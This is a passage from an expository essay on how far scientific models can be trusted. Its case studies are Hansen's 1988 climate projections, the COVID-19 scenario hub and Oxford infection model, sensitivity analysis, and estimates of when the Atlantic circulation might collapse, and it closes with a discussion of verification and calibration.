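Modellers can also change what they assert without using any of these words. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* with a made-up result from an energy system model. In the example, modellers add a policy that protects investors from some risk, and onshore wind power in the model increases.

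| Type of statement | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | What happened? | With the policy added, the model built 20–50% more onshore wind. |
| Predictive | What will happen? | Onshore wind capacity will be 20–50% higher with the policy than without it. |
| Prescriptive | What should we do? | The government ought to take on some of the investors' risk. |
| Diagnostic | How does it work? | Offsetting risk lowers interest rates, which makes investment in onshore wind more cost-effective. |

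Only the descriptive statement follows from the model run alone, and it describes the model rather than the world. The predictive statement also requires the model to be adequate and the rest of the scenario to come true. The prescriptive statement requires someone to decide that more onshore wind is worth what the policy costs, and an energy model cannot determine whether it is.

Elder and colleagues recommend the diagnostic statement because people can test it without the model. An economist could check whether lenders really charge less when a government takes on some of the risk. The researchers consider predictive statements about energy systems inherently unreliable, partly because so many inputs are uncertain. If each of a model's ten inputs is equally likely to turn out low, central or high, the central scenario is only one of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations. Inputs can also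 turn out very different from what people expected. With 15 independent inputs that follow a bell curve, there is about an even chance that at least one will end up more than two standard deviations from its expected value. Solar power was largely absent from energy projections around 2000 and is now central to planning.

The drawback of their advice is that the diagnostic statement leaves out the 20–50%, and a finance ministry would want to know whether the policy adds 2% or 50% before paying for it. A conditional statement can keep the number by saying that *if* interest rates respond as they do in the model and building costs stay within the range the modellers tried, the policy adds 20–50%. Elder and colleagues would probably reply that people soon forget the "if". But they also warn that a model's results can come from a coding error or from its assumptions, and critics can at least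 see where to look when the conditions are stated with the number.

### Checking the 1988 warming projections

When a projection turns out to be wrong, the scenario it assumed may not have occurred, the model may be wrong, or both. In 1988, the climate scientist James Hansen and his colleagues published projections of global warming that featured prominently in testimony to the US Congress. These projections show how researchers can separate the two sources of error.

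Hansen's team ran one climate model with three scenarios. In Scenario A, emissions grew so fast that they "must eventually be on the high side of reality". Scenario C assumed more drastic cuts than most people had imagined. The team called Scenario B, which was in the middle, "perhaps the most plausible of the three". By 2017, the projection for Scenario B had overestimated the warming since 1988 by about 54%, and critics cited this as evidence that climate models predict too much warming.

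Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), re-examined Hansen's projections along with others published between 1970 and 2001, 17 in all. They treated each one as a prediction "conditional upon a specific forcing scenario". Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by things such as greenhouse gases, in watts per square metre. A climate modeller has to get the physics right, they argue, but nobody can expect her to foresee economic growth and technology. So they compared how much warming each model gave per unit of forcing with how much the Earth had actually warmed per unit of forcing. They expressed both as

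implied TCR = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

where ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing from human activity, and 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. TCR stands for transient climate response, which is roughly the warming at the time carbon dioxide has doubled.

Suppose a model projected 0.3°C of warming per decade as forcing rose by 0.6 watts per square metre, and the world then warmed by 0.2°C per decade as forcing rose by 0.4. The projection was 50% too warm. But the implied transient climate response (TCR) is 1.85°C for both the model and the world, so the entire error came from the scenario's forcing.

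The researchers called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Before the correction, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent, four showed too much warming and three showed too little. After the correction, 14 were consistent.

Hansen's Scenario B was among those that became consistent with observations. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the best estimate of actual forcing, mainly because the scenario had too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of gases that includes the CFCs once common in refrigerators. This explains much of the 54% error, but dividing 1.54 by 1.27 still leaves about 21% too much warming per unit of forcing. Some of that excess comes from comparing different temperatures. The models give air temperatures everywhere, while the observed record uses water temperatures at sea, which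 lowers the observed trend by about 7%. The rest is within the uncertainty of the observations. So Hansen's model may have been somewhat too sensitive, but much less so than it appears from the uncorrected figures.

The critics still have a fair point about Scenario B. The team called it the most plausible scenario, so readers could reasonably treat it as close to a forecast, and as a forecast it was too warm.

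Comparing warming per unit of forcing can also reveal errors in projections that got the temperature about right. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time the oceans take to heat up, so they warmed too much per unit of forcing. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, and the two errors roughly cancelled. According to RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, a 1972 projection by J. S. Sawyer was the most accurate of the early ones on both temperature and forcing, though this was partly luck.

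The method assumes that warming is proportional to forcing, which fails if forcing changes too abruptly. In Scenario C, forcing stays roughly constant after 2000, but the oceans are still warming in response to earlier increases, so the warming per unit of forcing comes out too high. Scenario C fails the corrected test for this reason, although it uses the same model as A and B, which pass. "Consistent" is also a fairly lenient standard, because a projection passes more easily when the observations are uncertain. The result is strong evidence that these models got the global average about right, but the method does not test their projections of rainfall or regional climate.

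### Checking the pandemic scenarios

Epidemic modellers can run a similar check within months. In December 2020, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub brought together several modelling teams to work on the same questions. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) explain that the Hub projected "what would happen if" certain conditions held, whereas forecasters predict "what will happen". The Hub published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022, each covering the next three to twelve months. Most rounds had four scenarios that combined two uncertainties, such as whether vaccination would be high or low and whether a variant would be more or less transmissible.

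Howerton and colleagues first checked whether the scenarios' high and low assumptions lay on either side of what happened, as intended. The assumptions did so for 14 of the 19 uncertainties the researchers could evaluate. But in half of the rounds, a new variant that no scenario had included took over, on average 22 weeks after the projections began. The modellers cancelled another round before publication because Omicron had made it obsolete.

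To test the models separately from the scenarios' assumptions, the researchers kept only the scenarios closest to reality, and only the weeks before an unexpected variant became dominant. This left 31% of the original combinations of scenario and week. Well-calibrated 95% intervals would have contained the true numbers about 95% of the time. The intervals for all the teams' combined projections did so about 79% of the time, and those of a typical single team only about 40%. Combining the projections helped a great deal, but even the combined projections understated the uncertainty about what would happen *if* their assumptions held.

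The combined projections did better than assuming that cases, hospital admissions and deaths would stay at their current levels. They correctly identified whether the numbers were rising, flat or falling 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. But they identified only 24% of the increases, which hospitals most need to know about.

The projections for the Delta variant failed because of the models rather than the scenarios. In two rounds in 2021, the assumed range for how easily Delta spread included the true value, and in one the vaccination assumptions were also right, but the projections still missed the timing and size of the wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest that protection from vaccines faded faster than expected and that people changed their behaviour during a lull in early summer. When Omicron arrived, the teams had good early data from South Africa, and their projections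 matched the wave closely for three months.

These results probably overstate the models' accuracy a little, because the researchers chose the closest scenarios after they knew what had happened. The researchers suggest a stricter test, in which the teams would rerun the same models with the vaccination rates and variants that actually occurred.

### Can a projection be wrong?

A critic could say that this makes a model impossible to refute. Briggs (2014) argues in *A Scenario Is A Projection Is A Forecast* that a bad forecast comes from a flawed model, and that modellers cannot avoid that conclusion by saying afterwards that the forecast was only a projection.

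The objection is correct if we read "if" as the material conditional used in logic, which counts "if A, then C" as true whenever A is false. On that reading, every projection for a scenario that never occurs is automatically true. If the government does take measures, for example, it is true both that a million people will die if it takes none and that nobody will. Godfrey-Smith's conditionals instead concern what *would* happen, so two modellers who give opposite answers for the same scenario cannot both be right, even if the scenario never occurs.

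A modeller who publishes a projection for others to use also claims that the model is adequate for that use. Without this claim, she would assert almost nothing, because the full prediction begins "if the model is adequate". She could respond to any failed projection by saying that the model must have been inadequate, so her statement was never false. The claim of adequacy, however, can fail. If the scenario occurs and the outcome is far outside the range, the model or its parameters were wrong. The Delta projections failed in this way, as did a 1971 climate model with unusually low sensitivity, which still showed too little warming after Hausfather and colleagues corrected its forcing.

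But Briggs is right that a modeller should not be able to choose the label after seeing the result. If she publishes the scenario and its inputs in advance, others can later work out how much of an error came from the scenario. Hausfather and colleagues could test Hansen's model three decades later because they could recover the forcing behind each of his scenarios.

Pielke proposes running the model over past decades with the forcing that actually occurred, which tests it without waiting for new observations. Such a run is called a hindcast. Modellers may have adjusted their parameters to match those same decades, in which case a good match is weaker evidence. Hausfather and colleagues chose projections published before the observations existed partly for this reason.

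Projections are hardest to check when they describe scenarios that people avoid. Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, write that epidemic models are "notoriously poor at forecasting" but excel at comparing scenarios. Forecasts are regularly compared with what happens, so their weaknesses are easy to find. But if a model projects 100,000 deaths without government action, and the government acts, nobody can observe whether that figure was right. The unchecked epidemic in Imperial College London's Report 9 of March 2020, for example, never happened. Modellers can still enter the measures the government took and check whether the model gives roughly the right number of deaths. A good match also supports the figure for inaction, but less strongly, because people might behave very differently in an epidemic that nobody was trying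 to stop.

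## How much of a model's answer comes from its assumptions?

Eight days after Imperial College published Report 9 in March 2020, a group at the University of Oxford that included José Lourenço and Sunetra Gupta gave journalists a draft paper with another model of the British epidemic. In one of the paper's scenarios, 68% of the British population had already caught the virus, while in another about 5% had. Both scenarios matched the recorded deaths, and the difference came mainly from one number that the researchers had assumed.

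### From deaths to infections

In March 2020 nobody knew how many people in Britain had caught the virus, because people with mild symptoms or none rarely had a test. Deaths were much easier to count. A modeller who knows what share of infected people die can divide the number of deaths by that share to get the number of infections. The UK had recorded about 400 deaths when the paper came out, which implies 40,000 infections if the virus kills 1% of the people it infects, or 4 million if it kills 0.01%.

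Those infections happened some time before the deaths. Simon Gubbins of the Pirbright Institute, who studies how viruses spread, put the delay at around 17 days in comments for the Science Media Centre, a British press office that sends experts' reactions to journalists. If infections double every three days, they multiply by about 51 in that time, so 40,000 infections would become 2 million, and 4 million would become 203 million, three times the population of the UK. Anyone who assumes a risk of 0.01% must therefore also assume that the epidemic has already slowed, for example because the virus is running out of people to infect.

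The Oxford team used an SIR model, which divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected or recovered. In simplified form, the number of deaths by a given day is

D = N × ρ × θ × z

where N is the population, ρ is the share of people at risk of severe disease, θ is the chance that someone with severe disease dies, and z is the share of the population that had caught the virus about 17 days earlier.

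In *Has over half of the UK already been exposed to COVID-19?*, the actuary Stuart McDonald explains the model's inputs to a group of colleagues who were following the pandemic. The researchers looked for combinations of inputs that closely reproduced the first 15 days of deaths in each country, which included 144 deaths in the UK and 197 in Italy. Earlier studies supported most of their choices, including θ and the assumption that each infected person would at first infect between 2.25 and 2.75 others. But for ρ they tried values from 0.1% to 10% without justifying any of them.

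| Share of people at risk of severe disease (ρ) | Share of the UK infected by 19 March |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 5% |
| 1% | 36–40% |
| 0.1% | 68% |

The formula shows how all three could fit. Once N and θ are settled, the death count fixes only ρ multiplied by z, so a modeller who makes ρ ten times smaller can make z ten times larger and get the same number of deaths. She can do that by starting the epidemic earlier. In the 68% scenario, the virus began to spread 38 days before the first recorded death. (The figures for 19 March do not rise tenfold from row to row, because an epidemic in an SIR model slows as fewer people are left to infect.)

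### "Coronavirus may have infected half of UK population"

The Financial Times published the story under this headline on 24 March. Live Science's *Has half the UK already caught COVID-19?* reports that the Evening Standard, the Daily Mail and The Sun followed. City A.M., a London business newspaper, ran *Coronavirus may have infected half of UK population, according to experts*. The word "may" makes that headline hard to call false, but the headline omits the condition that only about one person in a thousand is at risk of severe disease.

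Paul Klenerman, who co-wrote the paper, told the news agency AFP the next day that the model "wasn't supposed to predict any particular outcome", as Galey reports in *British study shows unknowns of COVID-19 spread* (2020). He said the aim was to show how widely the possible infection rates varied, and therefore how badly Britain needed antibody blood tests. In June, Gupta similarly told Ireland, in the interview *Sunetra Gupta*, that the study had laid out scenarios that fitted the data and that nobody yet knew which was right.

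The paper partly supports them. Its title called for antibody surveys, and its results section opened by saying that the approach "rests on the assumption" that very few people are at risk of serious illness. But it also said that the results "suggest" the epidemics had already produced "significant levels of herd immunity in both countries", meaning that enough people were immune to leave the virus fewer to infect. The results support that conclusion only for some values of ρ. Eastern Eye's *Coronavirus could have already infected half of UK population, says new study* quotes Gupta as saying that even if one person in a hundred falls seriously ill, "you still get to 35 per cent immunity". That is right for one in a hundred, but if one in ten falls seriously ill, the figure drops to about 5%.

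Gubbins told the Science Media Centre that the research was of good quality but did not show that over half the population had been infected. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse called widespread hidden infection a legitimate idea that remained "a hypothesis rather than fact". James Wood of Cambridge thought the paper was too speculative and open to over-interpretation. Martin Goodson, chair of the RSS Data Science Section, blamed the Financial Times in the section's *All models are wrong, but some are completely wrong* (2020) for basing a headline on a value of ρ that most researchers found highly implausible. The newspaper later changed the article but kept the headline. Goodson added in the comments that the Oxford team shared the responsibility because they had told the newspaper they were happy with its report.

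### What other evidence showed

Some evidence against the 68% scenario appeared within days. Tim Colbourn, an epidemiologist at University College London, pointed out that more than one in 1,000 people in Lombardy had already gone to hospital, more than the scenario allowed for even if everyone there caught the virus. Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, told Members of Parliament that results from Italian villages where every resident had taken a test were nowhere near the Oxford scenario.

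Kucharski (2020), in *Can we trust the Oxford study on Covid-19 infections?*, combined several sources to estimate how many people in Britain had been infected. Passengers on a quarantined cruise ship and on evacuation flights had been tested whether or not they felt ill, and these and other data suggested that 20–80% of infected people develop symptoms. His group estimated that Britain was recording one in 15 of the people with symptoms. With just over 8,000 confirmed cases, that gives 120,000 people with symptoms, and between 150,000 and 600,000 infections. Kucharski concluded that hundreds of thousands of people had probably caught the virus, but not tens of millions.

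The antibody surveys that people had called for came later. The Office for National Statistics (2020) reported that 6.78% of 885 people who gave blood by 24 May had antibodies (confidence interval 5.21% to 8.64%). Ward, Atchison and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 antibody prevalence in England following the first peak of the pandemic*, analysed home tests from more than 100,000 adults and estimated that 6.0% had antibodies by mid-July, with 13.0% in London. Excluding care homes, they estimated that an infected person's risk of death was 0.90%. In Italy, the ρ = 0.1% scenario had 80% of people infected by 6 March, but the Italian Ministry of Health's *Covid-19, the results of the seroprevalence survey illustrated* reports that 2.5% had antibodies.

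The assumption also turned out to be a poor one. *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection hospitalisation and infection fatality ratios over 23 months* estimates that 2.6% of infections in England in 2020 led to hospital treatment. If only 0.1% of England's 56 million people had been at risk of severe disease, more than half of those 56,000 people would have had to die by mid-July to account for the 30,180 confirmed deaths outside care homes.

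Gupta did not accept that the surveys settled the matter. In May 2020 she told UnHerd that many people fight off the virus without making detectable antibodies, and that the risk of death was probably closer to 1 in 10,000 than 1 in 1,000 (*Sunetra Gupta*, 2020). The journalist Tom Chivers later pointed out that, at 1 in 10,000, the 36,000 British deaths at the time would imply 360 million infections. Gupta (2021) replied that she had corrected herself within seconds to perhaps 5 in 10,000. That still implies 72 million infections, more than the population, although she also suspected that the official death count was much too high. She conceded that her estimates had been somewhat too optimistic, but still thought that around half the population had probably been exposed by May 2020, particularly in London and the South East.

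She is right that antibody surveys miss some infections. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some people produce few antibodies and that levels can fall after about 90 days. But the survey would have had to miss about ten of every eleven infected people for 68% of people to have caught the virus when only 6% tested positive. Ward and colleagues had already corrected for the test's known error rate, and most infected people produce antibodies.

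### Why a good fit does not pick out the true model

When the available data are not enough to choose between rival theories or models, philosophers say the data underdetermine the choice. The 144 British deaths underdetermined ρ, so a good fit to them was weak evidence for any one value. The frog egg's cycle underdetermined the parameters of the detailed cell model in much the same way.

The death counts were still informative. If half of the UK had caught the virus by early March and it killed 1% of them, there would have been about 330,000 deaths by 19 March, which the data ruled out. From the death counts, the researchers could work out which values of ρ and z went together, but not which pair was correct. More data on deaths might have helped a little, and McDonald thought the team could have used a longer series. An antibody survey helped most because it measures the number of infections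 without using ρ.

Underdetermination also makes it hard to say what went wrong when a prediction fails. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, since the scientist also relies on her instruments and on other theories. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) cites the historian Naomi Oreskes, who makes this point about models. A failed prediction may be due to the input data, the equations or the computer code. Gupta defended her hypothesis by questioning the antibody tests. Duhem's argument permits this, but such a defence needs its own evidence, in this case that the tests missed most infections.

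ρ was probably not the only thing wrong with the Oxford model. Even at ρ = 10%, the model had about 5% of the UK infected by 19 March, nearly the share that Ward and colleagues found in England in July, after the first wave. Most of the people in their survey who could date their symptoms fell ill in March and April, with a peak in the first week of April, so the true figure for 19 March must have been well below 5%. Gubbins had suggested that the virus spread too fast in the model because it treated the UK as a single population in which anyone could meet anyone else.

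### Sensitivity analysis

Modellers can test how much an answer depends on each assumption by changing the inputs and rerunning the model. Saltelli and colleagues distinguish uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain a prediction is, from sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs responsible for that uncertainty. People often confuse the two. The Oxford paper was partly a sensitivity analysis because it showed how the results changed with ρ. The newspapers reported one of the runs.

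The calculation from 400 deaths shows how the method works. Suppose the risk of death is either 0.5% or 1%, infections double every three or every five days, and the delay is 17 days. The number of people infected by now is then

| | Doubling every 5 days | Doubling every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death 1% | 422,000 | 2,032,000 |
| Risk of death 0.5% | 844,000 | 4,064,000 |

Many modellers change one input at a time. Starting from the top left, halving the risk of death adds 422,000 infections, and faster doubling adds 1.61 million. Adding both increases to the starting figure gives 2.45 million infections, but changing both inputs together gives 4.06 million, because each input multiplies the effect of the other.

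A better method changes the inputs together and divides the variation in the results among them. For an input x and a result y, one common measure is

S = V(E(y | x)) / V(y)

Here E(y | x) is the average result when x has a given value, and V is the variance, a measure of spread. S is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we knew the true value of x. If all four cells in the table are equally likely, S is 73% for the doubling time and 19% for the risk of death, and the remaining 8% comes from the interaction between the two. A health service with money for only one study should therefore measure the doubling time.

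That advice depends on the ranges the modeller entered. If the risk of death could be as low as 0.1%, its share rises to 48% and the doubling time's share falls to 31%, so the study should measure the risk of death instead. A sensitivity analysis cannot show that an input matters if the modeller has given it too narrow a range.

Changing a model's inputs one at a time works less well when there are more of them. Saltelli and colleagues picture the possible combinations of three inputs as a cube with the modeller's best guess at the centre. Moving one input at a time takes her to the middle of each face but never to a corner, so all her runs lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube, but with ten inputs the corresponding sphere fills only a quarter of one per cent of the space. Yet the researchers reviewed highly cited sensitivity analyses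 from many fields and found that a large share explored the inputs inadequately.

Modellers have some innocent reasons for changing only one input at a time. They know what caused any difference in the result, and the model is less likely to crash than when they change several. Saltelli and colleagues also mention a less innocent reason: if a modeller honestly varies every input, the range of results may be too wide to be useful to whoever commissioned the work, and this may tempt her to narrow the input ranges until the answer looks better.

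### What a range leaves out

The Oxford model's range of 36–40% is narrow because it assumes that ρ is 1%. Across all three values of ρ, the results run from about 5% to 68%. Even this wider range assumes that the SIR model describes the country well, so the true figure could lie outside it.

Uncertainty about the value of ρ is called parameter uncertainty. The modeller's equation includes the right quantities, but she does not know the value of one of them. She can reduce this uncertainty by measuring that quantity, and show how much it matters by trying different values.

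Structural uncertainty is doubt about a model's equations. Paul Hunter, a professor of medicine at the University of East Anglia, complained that as far as he could tell the Oxford model treated everyone with the virus as equally infectious, whether or not they had symptoms. If that assumption is wrong, changing the value of ρ won't correct it. Modellers can try to reduce structural uncertainty by building models with different structures, but they can't test structures that nobody has thought of.

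Scenario uncertainty is doubt about which scenario will occur. It hardly affected the Oxford result, because the team was estimating infections up to a date that had already passed. It matters more in long-range climate projections. In 2009, the climate scientists Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton estimated that natural variability and differences between models cause most of the uncertainty about global temperature over the next few decades, while differences between emissions scenarios cause most of it by the end of the century.

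A stated range may cover only one of these. Suppose a modeller gives a 95% interval that allows for parameter uncertainty, and an expert thinks there is an 80% chance that the model's structure is adequate. If it is inadequate, she thinks the interval has a 30% chance of containing the answer anyway. For her, the probability that the interval contains the answer is

(0.80 × 0.95) + (0.20 × 0.30) = 82%

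She cannot get the 80% or the 30% from the model. Leonard Smith, a statistician who works on forecasting, thinks anyone who presents probabilities from a model should also estimate how likely the model is to be irrelevant, but few modellers do.

### Model-land

*Escape from model-land* (2019), by Erica Thompson and Smith, uses "model-land" to mean an imaginary world in which the model is perfect and such a 95% interval is correct. A modeller there can calculate the best policy and the exact probability of a flood, and more computing power always brings better answers. People in the real world need a reason to rely on these answers, and Thompson and Smith describe two ways to provide one.

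One way to judge how far to trust a model is to compare its forecasts repeatedly with what happened, using data the modellers did not have when they built it. This is possible for tomorrow's weather. If it has rained on 70% of the days for which forecasters gave a 70% chance of rain, people can trust the next 70% forecast whatever they think of the equations. When forecasts reach too far ahead for such a record to exist, people have to rely on expert judgement. Someone who understands both the model and what it represents has to say how far to trust the results, and for which questions.

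*Wizards of Climate Science* (Smith, 2024) describes how the Andes are about two kilometres too low in HadCM3, a widely used climate model, because the model divides the world into large squares and gives each of them one height. The modellers knew the real height of the mountains but simplified them so that the program would run fast enough. At first, the resulting errors may affect only local weather. But if the model gets rainfall over the Amazon wrong, it will also get the forest's response wrong, and after some decades this could affect the simulated climate elsewhere. Smith calls such omissions "known neglecteds" and thinks scientists could estimate when each of them will begin to make a model misleading.

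He also objects to presenting climate models' results as anomalies, which are differences from an average. Subtracting a model's own average hides the fact that its simulated world is too warm or too cold, just as subtracting a thermometer's average removes its constant error.

Scientists often run several models and report how far their results spread. Smith argues that this spread need not be a probability. Running one model many times with different inputs shows how sensitive that model is, while running many different models shows how diverse the current models are. The share of models that give a particular result can change without anyone learning anything about the climate. Suppose nine out of ten models give less than 3 degrees of warming for some scenario, and the tenth gives more. If five research groups then adopt the tenth model with small changes, six out of 15 models give more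 than 3 degrees. Treating these shares as probabilities would raise the chance of more than 3 degrees from 10% to 40%.

Different models may all share a false assumption, like the versions of the pesticide model, because they are not a random sample of all possible models. The truth may therefore lie outside the whole range of their results. In its 2013 report, the IPCC partly allowed for this. It took the range that covered the middle 90% of the models' results for global warming under a given scenario, then used expert judgement to lower the probability that the real figure would fall inside it from 90% to "likely", which it defines as at least 66%.

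However, the experts formed their judgement partly by working with the same models, and the engineer with a sea wall to build may prefer a doubtful probability to none. Thompson and Smith's argument is a reason for her to ask for evidence about the particular quantity she needs, not a reason to ignore the models, and that evidence may support using them. Smith considers the claim that greenhouse gases will go on trapping energy as solid as science gets. He has much less confidence in model results about circulation and about what will happen where and when.

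### Dating the collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation is a system of currents that carries warm water north near the surface. The water cools, sinks in the far north and flows back south deep below the surface. Melting ice and extra rain make the northern water less salty and therefore lighter, so it sinks less readily. Many scientists think the circulation could pass a tipping point and collapse, which would make northern Europe much colder. In 2021 the IPCC expected the circulation to weaken this century and had "medium confidence" that it would not collapse abruptly before 2100.

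In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen tried to estimate when the circulation would collapse. Scientists have measured it continuously only since 2004, so the Ditlevsens used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland, which go back to 1870, as a substitute. They subtracted twice the change in the global average sea surface temperature to remove the effect of global warming.

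They then looked for signs that the system was becoming less stable. A ball in a deep bowl rolls back quickly after a push. In a shallow bowl it rolls back slowly, so small pushes move it further and each position resembles the last one more closely. Near a tipping point, the fluctuations in a climate record should likewise become larger and last longer, and the Ditlevsens found both changes. To get a date, they assumed the simplest kind of tipping point, in which the state X of the circulation follows

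dX/dt = −A(X − m)² − λ + random disturbances

where A and m are constants and λ is a negative number that rises towards zero. The circulation has a stable state as long as λ is below zero, and it recovers from small disturbances at the rate 2√(A|λ|). When λ reaches zero, the stable state disappears. The Ditlevsens assumed that λ rises in a straight line, estimated the line from the temperature record and extended it to zero. Their central estimate for the collapse was 2057, with a 95% interval of 2025 to 2095.

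The predicted date of collapse depends heavily on the assumption about how λ changes. Suppose the rate of recovery has halved in the 100 years since the decline began. The rate is proportional to the square root of |λ|, so |λ| has fallen to a quarter of its initial value, three quarters of the way to zero. If λ keeps moving toward zero at a steady pace, the collapse comes in year 133. If the rate of recovery falls at a steady pace instead, the collapse comes in year 200. Both assumptions fit the same starting point and the same halving, but the dates they give for the collapse are 67 years apart.

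The Guardian reported in its headline that the Gulf Stream could collapse "as early as 2025", and Live Science also put 2025 in its headline. That year was the lower end of the 95% interval. With equal tails, such an interval leaves only a 2.5% chance of an earlier date if every assumption behind it is right. No collapse happened in 2025, but that is very weak evidence against an estimate centred on 2057. The Gulf Stream is also distinct from the overturning circulation. Wind drives much of the Gulf Stream, and it would continue if the overturning circulation collapsed.

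Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues tested the method in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (2024). They objected to assuming that past trends will continue in a straight line, and to using one patch of sea to represent the whole circulation. The temperature record is also a problem, because few ships took measurements in the nineteenth century and researchers have filled many gaps with estimates. A change in the number of real measurements can make the recorded fluctuations grow or shrink when nothing in the ocean has changed. When Ben-Yami and colleagues repeated the calculation with other datasets and other measurements to represent the circulation, they got tipping dates from 2050 to 8065.

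Their result shows that the 70-year interval allowed for the randomness in one temperature series, given one model of tipping, but not for the choice of series or model. When they varied some of those choices, the interval became too wide to use, though the circulation could still collapse this century.

Large climate models have not settled the question either. In 2025 Jonathan Baker and colleagues ran 34 of them under extreme conditions, such as a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. The circulation weakened in all of them but did not stop completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. Later that year Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues found that in models run beyond 2100, the northern part of the circulation often shut down in the following century under high emissions. Part of the difference between the two results comes from definitions, because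 a weak, shallow remnant of the circulation can count as survival in one study and as a shutdown in the other. Climate scientists broadly expect the circulation to weaken this century but disagree about how likely a collapse is. The models may also share errors that affect the answer, such as in how they represent the melting of Greenland's ice.

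## When does a model's result become an established fact?

Some claims that first came from models are now established facts, while others, such as the claim that the Atlantic circulation will collapse this century, are still unsettled. One well-known argument is that nobody can ever show that a model of nature is true.

### Verification, validation and confirmation

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) is mainly about models of groundwater and rock. The US government was relying on such models to judge whether nuclear waste would be safe under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. People working on the project described models as "verified" or "validated", and Oreskes and colleagues objected to both words.

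To verify a claim is to establish that it is true. "Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" (Oreskes et al., 1994) argues that this is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where nothing outside the system can affect the answer. Natural systems are open. For instance, a groundwater model requires a value for how easily water passes through each block of rock, but the blocks may be kilometres wide, while the measurements usually come from much smaller samples.

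In their example, a writer says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but a visitor finds nobody at home and decides that the statement was false. The writer has gone out because her mother has died. Her statement was incomplete rather than false, because it didn't allow for emergencies.

Suppose instead that the visitor finds her at home and concludes that it is raining. He could be wrong, because she may be working at home on a sunny day. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Even if A leads to C, the fact that C has happened does not prove A. A modeller makes the same mistake if she argues that her model must be correct because it matches the observations, as a correct model would.

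Still, the visitor has learned something. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100, and the writer stays at home on all of those and on 14 of the 70 dry days. She is then at home on 44 days, 30 of them wet, so a visitor who finds her there can raise the estimated chance of rain from 30% to 68%. Oreskes and colleagues call this weaker kind of support "confirmation". It grows with the number and variety of observations that match the model. A single match adds less support if it would often have happened even with a wrong model. If the writer worked at home every day, the visitor would learn nothing about the weather by finding her there.

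"Validation" has several meanings. Oreskes and colleagues accept calling a model valid if it is consistent and has no detectable flaws, but the US Department of Energy used the word for showing that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some ecologists considered validation essential and others considered it impossible. Many engineers use "verification" for checking that a program does what its designers intended, and "validation" for checking that the model is accurate enough for its purpose. Both checks are achievable, but a member of the public who hears that a model of a waste site is "verified" may take this to mean that the site is safe.

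### Calibration

Modellers often know a system's past behaviour better than the parameters that produced it, so they adjust the parameters until the model's output matches the existing data. This is called calibration. It is a sensible way to estimate parameters, but the resulting match is weak evidence for the model.

Suppose the town planner's census records show 33,649 people 20 years ago and 50,000 today. Growth of 2% a year matches both figures, and so does a straight line that adds about 818 people every year. Each formula has two adjustable numbers, a starting population and a rate of growth, so she could have made either one fit almost any two censuses, however the town was really growing. Yet the first formula predicts 90,568 people 30 years from now, and the second predicts about 74,500.

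A census from ten years ago that she had not used would be a better test. The first formula gives 41,017 people for that year and the second 41,824, so an accurate count could favour one of them. Hydrologists do something similar when they calibrate a model on part of their data and compare it with the rest. But Oreskes and colleagues report that the model usually matches the rest poorly, and that the modellers then adjust the parameters again. They have then used all their data for calibration and have none left to test the model.

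Even a model that passes a test of this kind can fail later. An error too small to notice over 20 years may become large over 200, and the system may change. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five groundwater models whose predictions researchers had checked against later events. None of the predictions was accurate. Modellers had calibrated several of the models on a few years of data that did not cover the range of conditions the site could experience.

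### Does the argument single out models?

Oreskes and colleagues accept that their argument applies well beyond models. "We can never verify a scientific hypothesis of any kind," they write. If verifying means proving beyond any possible doubt, nobody can verify that smoking causes cancer or that the Earth orbits the Sun, yet scientists treat both as established facts. The argument is therefore a good reason to stop calling models "verified", but not a reason to doubt a result because it came from a model. Someone who rejects a climate projection on these grounds would also have to reject the link between smoking and cancer.

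They could answer that a large simulation contains far more uncertain assumptions than a claim about smoking, and they do say that the problem is more obvious for complex hypotheses. That is a fair reason for caution, but the difference is one of degree, and enough testing can justify a great deal of trust in a complicated model.

Oreskes and colleagues list meteorology among the sciences whose models always represent open systems, and by their definition nobody has verified a weather model. But a forecaster who predicts the next day's temperature can check each forecast a day later, and after ten years she has about 3,650 results. Meteorologists compare such results with a simple alternative, such as assuming that every day will be average for the time of year. If that assumption is wrong by 4 degrees on average and the forecasts are wrong by 1 degree, the forecasts have removed three quarters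 of the error, an improvement that forecasters call skill.

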